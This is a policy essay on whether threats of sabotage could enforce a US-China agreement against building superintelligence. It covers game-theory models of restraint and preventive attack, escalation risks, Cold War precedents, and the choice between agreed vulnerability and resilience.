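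For example, suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is one quarter, so the gain from accelerating alone is 20. The table shows one country's average payoff.

| What the countries do | If the shared danger costs 10 | If it costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

Abraham and colleagues do not include sabotage, but it would fit into their model. Suppose the cautious country could sabotage an accelerating rival just enough to raise its own chance of winning from 25 to 40 percent. The gain from accelerating alone would fall from 20 to 8, below a shared cost of 10, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Such mild sabotage is enough because, when both countries hold back, each still has an even chance of reaching AGI first. The leader would have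 no such chance under an agreement that forbids superintelligence, so deterring it would take a stronger threat.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Let $p$ be the chance that a round passes without AGI. Let $R_1$ be a country's return from ordinary AI in such a round if neither accelerates, and $R_2$ its return if it alone does. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

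$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\right] < R_1 - R_2$$

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the expression in square brackets is 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the payoff from restraint has to be about 1.1 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to be 10 higher. An agreement that is easy to keep while AGI seems distant may therefore become harder to keep as AGI approaches.

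Countries can also threaten to respond to any acceleration by accelerating permanently. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and mutual restraint benefits both countries more in the meantime than mutual acceleration. But the two countries in their model are identical, so each has equal reason to fear the other's acceleration. When breakout times are very unequal, the slower state cannot deter the leader by threatening to speed up its own programme, so it needs to threaten another penalty, such as sabotage. The model also assumes that both countries know all the payoffs and see the dangers in the same way, which is probably not true of rivals.

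Roussel and colleagues allow for a gap between the countries. Each chooses to race or pause, and the result depends mainly on the size of the gap and how bad a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If the loss is bad enough, both countries pause without any threat. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, similarly regard mutual restraint as the rational choice for the United States and China. If the loss seems milder, both countries may race, or each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In another case, the leader pauses but the slower country races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

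The temptation to race is greatest when the countries are almost level, because cutting corners on safety could then decide who wins. This is a reason against making breakout times equal. A clear leader can be careful with less risk of losing, and in this model the slower state is often the one that needs deterring. But the model fits an open race better than an agreement that the leader might secretly abandon, because each side chooses its policy only once and cannot attack the other.

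*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion by comparing an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike becomes less attractive as nuclear war becomes more destructive. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, $I$ its cost and $D$ the damage from retaliation if it fails. A state will strike only if success is worth more than

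$$\frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

If $\pi$ is one half and $I$ is 10, this threshold is 120 when $D$ is 100 and 1,020 when $D$ is 1,000. In the paper's AGI race, the threshold does not depend on $D$. Waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival can cause one anyway, and the loser cannot retaliate against a country that dominates every field.

The disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is about whether holding back makes anyone safer. It does if the rival also pauses, but not if the rival will race regardless. A state that could stop its rival through sabotage would gain some safety by waiting, even if the rival would not pause voluntarily. The paper's reason for ruling out retaliation does not apply to sabotage, because the attack would come before the rival became dominant.

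### When sabotage tempts both sides

The ability to sabotage a rival also creates a temptation to use it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes sabotage in a model of the United States and China. In the model, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate. But in a single round, each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other chooses, so both choose it.

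Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and powerful new weapons that AGI might lead to. Each makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, because repeated dealings often help rivals cooperate, as they can in Abraham and colleagues' model. Root's countries have reason to cooperate only in a further version, in which the dangers of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation accumulate over time.

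In MAIM, states hold their attacks back to deter a breakout. In Root's single round, a country gains from sabotage even if its rival has done nothing wrong. This matters for the leader's decision, because complying is no longer worth 0 if a complying leader still expects attacks. Let $L$ be the average loss it expects while it complies. The threat then deters it only if

$$q > \frac{G+L}{G+C}$$

If $G$ and $C$ are both 100, and there is a 30 percent chance that the slower state would attack even without a breakout, at the same cost to the leader, then $L$ is 30. The chance of successful sabotage needed to deter a breakout rises from 50 to 65 percent. If $L$ reached 100, no threat would deter the leader. The slower state's promise not to attack if the leader holds back therefore has to be as convincing as its threat of sabotage.

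Fear of a rival's breakout adds to $L$ in the same way. Unequal breakout times may help a little here, because a leader that could restart and still finish first has less to fear from complying than a state that could not.

### What players do in exercises

People in tabletop exercises have behaved more like the countries in Root's single round than like those in MAIM. In the exercises Abecassis describes, even physical strikes did not halt AI development, and the American and Chinese teams seem to have accepted sabotage as an ongoing burden rather than a reason to stop.

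Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes similar behaviour in another strategy game, typically played by four teams representing governments and companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to prevent the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. They had also noticed that technology companies tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Chip supply disruptions slowed progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

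Such games are useful for finding moves that planners have overlooked, but they provide very little evidence of how likely those moves are. The rules or the organisers decide how much delay an attack causes, so a finding that sabotage slows AI without stopping it may only reflect the game's assumptions. The players also risk nothing by starting a war. Abecassis calls his own experience a limited sample. Even if sabotage had failed to halt AI in all of ten independent games, its true success rate under the same rules could still be as high as about 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

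## Whether the slower state would carry out the threat

In the earlier calculation, sabotage had about a 31 percent chance of stopping the leader if the slower state was certain to order it. If the leader thought the order was only 60 percent likely, that chance would fall to about 18 percent, and the threatened loss would have to be about 4.4 times the prize instead of 2.3. A leader might well have such doubts, because carrying out the threat means attacking a nuclear-armed country that has not attacked anyone.

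### How a leader could deter sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the leading state could deter sabotage, just as its rival hopes to deter a breakout. It could commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its projects so that an attack would probably fail, and hide enough about them that its rival would not know where to strike. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

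A simple comparison shows how this could work. Let $e$ be the chance that an attack stops the breakout, $u$ the chance that the breakout would otherwise end in the slower state's domination, and $H$ the harm of being dominated. Let $w$ be the chance that the attack leads to a major war, and $W$ the harm of that war. The attack is worthwhile only if

$$e\,u\,H > w\,W$$

The table uses invented figures, with $u$ at 70 percent, $H$ at 100 and $W$ at 200.

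| Attack | Chance it stops the breakout | Chance it starts a major war | Average harm avoided | Average harm from war | Worth ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 20% | 1% | 14 | 2 | Yes |
| Open cyberattack | 30% | 5% | 21 | 10 | Yes |
| Missile strike | 60% | 30% | 42 | 60 | No |

With these figures, the slower state would hack the leader but not bomb it. Even if the breakout were certain to leave it dominated by the leader, the expected benefit of a missile strike would only equal the expected harm. If the leader convinced it that an open cyberattack carried a 15 percent risk of war, only a covert one would still be worthwhile. The most believable threat is therefore a covert cyberattack, which would also achieve the least, probably delaying the leader by only weeks.

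Retaliation in kind might not deter a slower state. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's more valuable ones. The leader would have to threaten something its rival valued more, such as the rival's military bases, and the rival might doubt that the leader would carry out such a threat over a data centre. Mueller suggests that a government could make the threat more convincing by making public commitments that would be damaging to abandon, or by placing likely targets near civilians so that an attack would seem more likely to escalate. The second suggestion is the opposite of MAIM's advice to build data centres far from cities.

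### What American policy threatens

Wildeford and Delaney cite the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as evidence that sabotage could bring a nuclear response. They say it declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. The review's wording was less direct. The administration wrote that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilians, on infrastructure, and on nuclear forces or the systems that control them. The definition did not name cyberattacks, but a cyberattack could clearly qualify.

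The Biden administration left out those examples in its 2022 review but kept much of the ambiguity. It said the fundamental role of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, but that they were also needed to deter a narrow range of other strategic attacks with very serious consequences. It considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first and decided against it.

Neither review gives China much reason to expect a nuclear response to a sabotaged training run. A cyberattack that blacked out a large region to stop one data centre would be much riskier. Mueller is certain that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of nuclear retaliation, but neither side can be sure in advance where the threshold lies, so a cautious slower state would stay well below it.

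China has promised since its first nuclear test never to use nuclear weapons first. If China took the lead and the United States sabotaged its AI projects, a nuclear response from Beijing would break that promise. China could still retaliate with conventional missiles or attacks on American infrastructure.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that China would successfully sabotage an American bid for superintelligence. He arrives at this by multiplying three estimates. The first is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect such a bid to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

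The same estimates also imply how likely the other outcomes are.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, but the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The 28 percent includes cases in which China never attacks and cases in which its attacks achieve too little. The chance that a frightened China would order an attack must therefore be higher than 60 percent, unless its attacks were certain to work. The 17 percent covers cases in which China has done serious damage and the United States will not give way. These are probably the most likely to lead to war, although some might end in a long campaign of cyberattacks.

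The 25 percent is also not an estimate of how often deterrence would work. If Washington found the threat convincing and never attempted a breakout, China would have no reason to attack, so Delaney's second premise would fail even though deterrence had succeeded. The estimate also does not cover Russian sabotage or American sabotage of a Chinese project, although Delaney thinks similar reasoning applies to both, or whether the resulting arrangement would last. A six-month delay would also be too short in the worked example, where the slower state needs eleven months.

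Delaney argues that China would have strong reasons to carry out the threat. The United States has sometimes overthrown governments that it thought threatened its core interests, and no promise it made now could reliably bind it once it was dominant. He suggests that Washington could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block the creation of systems without this safeguard, but he doubts that it would accept such strict limits.

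China might still fail to see the danger in time, or think it could cope. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. China might also expect to follow closely behind the leader. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States win the race if they expected China to make better use of the technology. They would then want to steal American research and have good reason not to disrupt it.

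Readers of Delaney's review reached quite different figures. One put the chance that China would be worried enough to act at 90 percent, reasoning that it would want to keep up with the United States even if it did not fear domination. This reader gave a 95 percent chance of milder sabotage, only a 20 percent chance of direct strikes, and a 70 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these figures gives about 60 percent for milder sabotage and 13 percent for direct strikes, though the reader gave 17 percent for the latter. Another reader doubted that elderly party leaders would risk war over a danger that seemed so outlandish, especially since Chinese technology companies could always assure them that the companies were only slightly behind.

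All these figures are guesses, but the first reader's are useful because they separate mild attacks from severe ones. The slower state would probably need severe attacks to gain the months it requires, so the gap between mild and severe matters more to the leader's decision than the difference between 25 and 60 percent.

### What makes a preventive attack likely

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when leaders might go to war over artificial general intelligence. They apply a general framework for preventive war to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion.

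The framework has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes war and extreme demands the rival might make once it is stronger. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables from the published version in *Import AI 430*, the newsletter of an Anthropic co-founder.

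Some of these variables make the slower state in an AI agreement more likely to attack, and others make it less likely. A breakout could shift power suddenly and perhaps permanently, which is a strong reason to attack. But cyberattacks might not delay the leader for long enough, and missile strikes could start a nuclear war. A working agreement might also make conflict seem less inevitable, so after several peaceful years, a government might hesitate to attack on an uncertain warning. Clear proof of a breakout would change this, because it would show that the leader's promises were worthless.

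Burdette and Demelash argue that the risk is highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark thinks that telling governments how powerful AI may become seems better than keeping them ignorant, but that it could also make them more willing to attack. Sabotage threats have the same problem. A slower state has little reason to carry out its threat if it does not believe in superintelligence, but it may attack too soon if it believes in it fervently.

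This difficulty leads to opposite advice. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race might try to make China more concerned about superintelligence. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI if its rival feels insecure, though he admits that companies seeking investors have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

Hendrycks and Khoja are much more confident that states would act. They argue that capable states would be unlikely to do nothing while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage, and they assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as acting. A covert cyberattack is far from war, so sabotage could be common even if Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely. But if only something close to war would delay the leader for long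 enough, their finding makes the threat less credible.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state that already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly is more likely to attack than a state trying to stop a rival from gaining one. This is a problem for a sabotage regime because it suggests that the country that gets ahead may be more willing to use force than the country that falls behind.

### Cold War attacks that did not happen

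The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans wanted it to attack the Soviet Union before it lost its advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann was one of them. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The Truman administration disowned the speech. Days later, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

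Truman's advisers had already rejected preventive war in a planning document that April. They expected that a nuclear attack alone would not make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. Eisenhower privately wondered whether waiting would only make an eventual war worse, but his administration formally ruled out preventive war at the end of 1954.

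A decade later, the United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. In 1963 Kennedy, who feared a nuclear-armed China, had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help to stop China from getting the bomb or tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The State Department concluded in a 1964 study that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which would probably only delay the programme. In September, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack but were willing to reconsider if war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

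The Soviet Union also held back from attacking China's nuclear facilities. During the two countries' border conflict in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such an attack, and the response was discouraging.

In each case, the stronger country could survive without attacking. A few Chinese bombs would not have let Beijing dominate the United States, and even a large Soviet arsenal left America able to retaliate. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would have more reason to risk an attack, but its opponent would also be far more dangerous. China could not have hit the American mainland with a nuclear weapon in 1964, but now the United States and China could each retaliate within an hour.

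States have followed through against weaker opponents. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States joined it in bombing Iran's nuclear sites, but Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The reported American cyber sabotage of North Korea's missile tests is a closer precedent, because North Korea had nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that a slower state might well use hackers against a nuclear-armed leading state but would find it much harder to order an air strike.

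Desperation can overcome this caution. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which went to war with the United States because its leaders thought their position would only get worse. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel much the same. A war already under way can also make a state more willing to attack. In June 2025, Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy Russian bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike.

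### What the two governments have said

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects in 2026. This is weak evidence about their plans, since governments rarely announce covert operations. But it matters for deterrence, because a leader is unlikely to give much weight to an unstated threat.

American think tanks have been more open. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington research group CNAS, recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends that the US government prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has written that the government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China made a surprise breakthrough, even before it had finished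 building AGI. American agencies would first have to decide which sites to hit and with which weapons. These questions remain open, which suggests that the option is still far from a usable threat.

CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not the overriding goal it is in Silicon Valley. That fits the doubts about whether China would feel threatened enough to attack. CNAS also reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The two governments could use the channel to explain which projects alarm them, although publicly threatening sabotage might end the talks.

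An agreement could make sabotage easier to justify. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people now regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. If both governments had promised not to build superintelligence, a breakout would violate that promise, and other countries might accept some sabotage as a proportionate response. The leading state might also find it harder to win support for severe retaliation. But these effects depend on whether the slower state could convince others that the breakout was real.

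### How a limited attack could escalate

A slower state might intend only to disable one AI project, but the leading state would have to judge the purpose of the attack while it was happening. The Pentagon buys computing services from some companies that also run the largest AI data centres. If several of these companies' sites failed at once, American commanders might fear that China was trying to cripple US military communications before attacking Taiwan. They might then put forces on alert, and China could mistake the alert for preparations to attack.

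The leading state would find it harder not to retaliate if sabotage damaged civilian services. In 2017, Russian hackers released the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread around the world, paralysed the shipping company Maersk and cost businesses an estimated 10 billion dollars. An attack on an AI company's software could spread in a similar way. If a power cut aimed at a data centre also reached hospitals and people died, the leading state's government would face public demands for revenge, even if the attacker had not meant to harm anyone.

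The leader might also blame the wrong country. When malicious software disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, its code contained false clues that pointed to North Korea, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers with the attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make it easier to imitate another country's coding style and methods. Russia could then sabotage an American project and cause the United States to retaliate against China.

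Uncertainty about who is responsible for an attack makes covert sabotage easier to order, because the attacker may escape punishment. But Mueller observes that attacks small enough to hide may also have limited effects. A leading state that cannot identify the attacker has to choose between doing nothing, which invites more sabotage, and punishing a country that may be innocent.

Bad intelligence could start the process without any sabotage. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the military began planning a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that an analyst at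 Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and that the military had quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

Biddle's title overstates the facts, since seizing a ship would not necessarily have led to war. But the incident is relevant to sabotage because a false report that began on one analyst's computer led to preparations for using force against a nuclear power. A false report of an AI breakout could be harder to correct. A navy can keep a ship in sight while officials check the evidence, but the proof that a laboratory is complying may be inside its computers.

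There are also reasons to expect less escalation. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, and notes that leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large. One of Delaney's readers suggests that an American president under pressure to respond to sabotage could relieve that pressure by ordering cyberattacks on Chinese projects, which would be easier to justify than a wider war. After Stuxnet, Iran did not start a war, though American officials blamed it for later cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

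This is reassuring about covert sabotage but less so about missile strikes, which the leader could not ignore and would find hard to answer quietly. After a missile strike, each side would also have reason to fear the next attack. The leader might want to destroy the slower state's remaining weapons and network access, and the slower state might want to use them first. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

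### Whether sabotage threats create the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM, for the hair-trigger balance that Rehman and colleagues feared. They think escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate, and would prefer that governments agree on limited responses in advance.

The reply is persuasive when the alternative is an uncontrolled race. It is less persuasive when two states have already agreed to stop short of superintelligence, because the agreement has removed much of the pressure that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. If the states could make their breakout times more equal, the slower one would have less need to attack on an early and uncertain warning. If they rely on sabotage instead, that need remains, and the slower state's threat is believable partly because it is willing to act quickly.

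But the slower state would still have its hackers and missiles if it gave up an explicit threat. If its breakout time were still much longer and it suddenly suspected cheating, it might use them without the two governments sharing an understanding of what a limited attack looked like. The governments would therefore have reason to discuss sabotage under an unequal agreement, even if neither wanted to rely on it.

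## The leader's incentive to disarm the saboteur first

A leader that believes the threat of sabotage can still plan a breakout if it first makes sabotage less likely to succeed. Suppose a successful breakout is worth 100 to the leader, a sabotaged one is worth −100, and sabotage has a 60 percent chance of success. By the payoff formula used earlier, breaking out is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20, so the leader does better by keeping the agreement, which is worth 0. If the leader can cut that chance to 20 percent, breaking out is worth 60. The leader then does better by disarming the slower state and breaking out, as long as the disarming measures reduce its payoff by less than 60.

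The slower state could respond by threatening a larger loss, but this helps only up to a point.

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Value of breaking out if sabotage costs the leader 100 | Value if it costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −20 | −140 |
| 50% | 0 | −100 |
| 40% | 20 | −60 |
| 20% | 60 | 20 |
| 10% | 80 | 60 |

If sabotage costs 300, the threat still works after the leader has cut the sabotage's chance of success to 40 percent, but not at 20 percent.

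Disarming the saboteur may also cost the leader very little. The leader would want many of the same protections to guard against thieves and criminals, and money it would have spent anyway does not count against the 60.

### How a leader could disarm its rival

| Measure | Effect on the slower state's threat | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening sites and networks | Each attack does less damage | Protection against criminals and terrorists |
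| Dispersing chips | An attacker has to hit more targets | Cheaper land or more electricity |
| Secrecy | The rival notices a breakout later and knows less about where to strike | Protection of trade secrets |
| Expelling intruders from networks | Cyberattacks that the rival has prepared stop working | Routine security |
| Attacking the rival's means of sabotage | The rival has fewer agents, hacking tools or weapons | Hardly any |
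| Threatening retaliation | The rival is less willing to order an attack | Ordinary deterrence |

These measures can work even if each is modest. Suppose the slower state has a 90 percent chance of noticing a breakout in time, an 80 percent chance of ordering an attack if it notices, and an 83 percent chance of doing enough damage if it attacks. Sabotage then has about a 60 percent chance of success. If the leader reduces each figure by three-tenths, to 63, 56 and 58 percent, the overall chance falls to about 20 percent.

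A leader that discovers foreign hackers in its networks could leave them in place, watch them, let them see reassuring documents, and shut them all out on the day the breakout begins. The slower state would then lose much of its view of the project and many of its prepared attacks at once. The sudden loss of access would itself be a warning, but the slower state would have fewer ways to respond.

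Attacking the means of sabotage is riskier, especially when the targets are missiles. The leader could arrest agents or disable the servers that its rival's hackers use without coming close to war. But China's DF-26 missiles, for example, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so Beijing might mistake an attack on them for an attack on its nuclear forces.

### Why the slower state might strike early

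Mazarr argues that a leader can block an attack by reaching superintelligence first. If so, the leader has something like a veto over its rival's threat. The leader's cyber defences would probably improve as the breakout continues, so the slower state's chance of successful sabotage might keep falling.

If sabotage is becoming less likely to work, the slower state has a reason to attack before it has better evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leader is preparing a breakout, and it will know for certain in two months. Sabotage would have a 60 percent chance of success now but only a 20 percent chance in two months. If being dominated would be a harm of 100, attacking now prevents an average harm of 18 (0.3 × 0.6 × 100), and waiting prevents 6. The slower state gains 12 by attacking now, but there is a 70 percent chance that the leader it attacks is not preparing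 a breakout. Attacking now is better if the harm of that mistake is less than about 17 (12 ÷ 0.7) in the slower state's view. If sabotage would work just as well in two months, waiting would always be better, because the slower state would avoid the mistake and lose nothing.

A government might take that chance with a cyberattack, though it is unlikely to do so with a missile strike that could start a war. But hardening may take away the option of a cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a deterrent resting on missiles alone would be unstable, and that deterrence could become unstable even if only some of the leader's rivals lost the ability to hack or infiltrate its projects. It describes a scenario in which a state fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced system there, perhaps after the rival has begun to hide its work.

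The slower state could instead treat disarming itself as a red line. Let $n$ be the chance that it notices the measures and attacks while sabotage still has a 60 percent chance of success, and suppose that any such attack makes the leader drop its plan. The attack costs the leader 60 on average. Before counting the price of the measures, the plan is then worth

$$60(1-n) - 60n = 60 - 120n$$

This is negative if the slower state responds more than half the time. But a leader that only wanted to keep out thieves would take many of the same steps and face the same attacks. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's stricter test, hardening would confirm hostile intent if the leader had also ignored milder escalation and refused demands for transparency and negotiation. This would protect an innocent leader better but give a guilty one more time to finish disarming the saboteur.

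### Agreed vulnerability and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

As a remedy, MAIM's proponents suggest agreed vulnerability, in which states promise to leave their AI projects open to sabotage. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they agreed to reduce this to one area each.

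They also promised not to develop, test or deploy interceptors at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and they restricted the large radars that a nationwide defence would need. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota but shut that system down in 1976, after a few months of full operation.

Each country monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors, since the treaty did not provide for inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with this surveillance or deliberately conceal anything from it. They discussed suspicions in a joint body called the Standing Consultative Commission. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow said that it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the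 violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States could tolerate a six-year dispute because the radar never went into operation. A slower state with two months of warning would not have time for such a long dispute over whether a leader was protecting its data centres too well.

The treaty ended in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. But in 2018 he presented new weapons designed to get past American defences and described them as a response to the withdrawal.

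### Why AI security is harder to limit

Bush's objection would apply to an AI agreement from the first day. The United States lived with the ABM Treaty for decades because few other countries could reach it with missiles, but any AI laboratory already has to protect itself from criminals, terrorists and dishonest employees. Satellites can count missile interceptors, which have only one purpose, but they can't see a software update, and an update that stops Chinese military hackers from using a vulnerability stops everyone else from using it too.

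A promise to stay vulnerable would also be hard to word. The slower state cannot tell the leader which weaknesses it relies on, because the leader could then fix them. The leader cannot promise to preserve weaknesses it has not found, so it would have to promise not to look too hard for them. No company with valuable secrets could easily accept this, and neither side could check whether the leader was keeping its word.

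Negotiators might do better to limit only protections that satellites can see, such as buried data centres and missile defences around AI sites. This would fit Hendrycks and Khoja's milder request that states avoid hardening that looks like a drastic escalation. But it would help the United States much more than China, because it would preserve the threat of American missiles to Chinese sites but not the cyber access on which China mostly relies.

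Another possibility is to make laboratories secure enough to stop criminals but not the most capable states. Delaney advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race not to pursue security level 5, the top of RAND's scale for protecting AI models. Level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Without it, rivals could see more of each other's work, and cyberattacks would be more effective, so they would have less need for missiles. Delaney advises those who prefer the race to harden data centres in advance and invest in training that can run across several sites.

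A level of security in between is at least conceivable. The standard that Anthropic adopted for its strongest models in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and terrorists, but not states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic did not adopt it to reassure China, however, and the gap between criminals' and states' hacking abilities may not last. If AI gave criminals the skills of a state hacking agency, a laboratory could not keep criminals out without also keeping out states.

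Fear of losing control of AI makes the conflict worse. A slower state with this fear should want the leader to keep its AI systems on isolated networks and monitor them closely, but those measures would also make the systems harder for the slower state's hackers to reach.

Patell and Guest describe a mechanism that might keep a leader vulnerable to a rival without leaving it vulnerable to everyone. In their simplified example, a switch automatically cuts the power to important military data centres if their owner launches a first strike or breaks some other commitment. A leader that installed such a switch could defend itself against thieves and could still be stopped. But the switch would need a reliable trigger. Patell and Guest point out that recognising a first strike requires complex judgement, whereas a limit on where a system may operate only requires the system to establish its location.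 A breakout would probably be at least as hard to recognise as a first strike, so a simpler trigger, such as the number of chips connected to one another, might work better. The leader might still get around the switch by training new systems elsewhere.

### The case for resilience

Another school of thought rejects agreed vulnerability and seeks stability through resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. Mazarr's 2026 version, Resilient Equilibrium, includes concealing, dispersing and hardening AI projects, using active defences, better protecting power grids and other essential services, and training the public to cope with disruption. He also wants the United States to collect much more intelligence on foreign AI and to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind.

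Frelinger and Mueller propose a related strategy called AGI Rideout. Its goal is for the United States to get through the transition to artificial general intelligence without a strategic disaster, whatever course the transition takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them.

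Both strategies draw on the nuclear stability of the Cold War. In the earlier nuclear example based on *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where retaliation means a loss of 100, an attacker with a 50 percent chance of disarming its enemy needs a prize of more than 120. If the enemy hides its missiles well enough to cut that chance to 10 percent, the prize has to exceed 1,000. Protection makes a first strike pointless, so neither side has to rush.

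Resilience would also make a slower state less tempted to sabotage the leader early, because an attack with little chance of success is not worth a war. But in the earlier example, cutting the chance of successful sabotage from 60 to 20 percent also raised the value of a breakout from −20 to 60. A leader that followed either strategy would weaken the threat the slower state relied on, even if the leader did not intend to break out.

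In return, Mazarr proposes that the United States offer the slower state more openness about American policy and restraint in using new AI-enabled powers, besides the promise not to attack its AI programme. The two countries could also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the slower state would also keep forces able to retaliate if the leader used superintelligence against it.

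These forces would deter the leader from using a superintelligence, whereas sabotage is meant to prevent it from building one. If superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, deterring its use may be enough, because the slower state would have time to respond to each new capability. The leader would also have less to gain from a breakout. If the prize were 20 instead of 100, breaking out would be worth −4 to the leader even if the chance of sabotage fell to 20 percent. But if a recursion could quickly produce a way to disarm other nuclear powers, the slower state would have traded its best chance to intervene for a retaliatory force that might not survive. Retaliation would also be useless against an AI system that nobody controlled.

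A slower state could benefit from its own resilience. A paper from RAND argues that if damaging AI incidents become common, the ability to manage them could be a strategic advantage, and that countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI might pull ahead later. This is encouraging for a country a few months behind in a long competition, but much less so for one that expects the winner to prevent any later competition.

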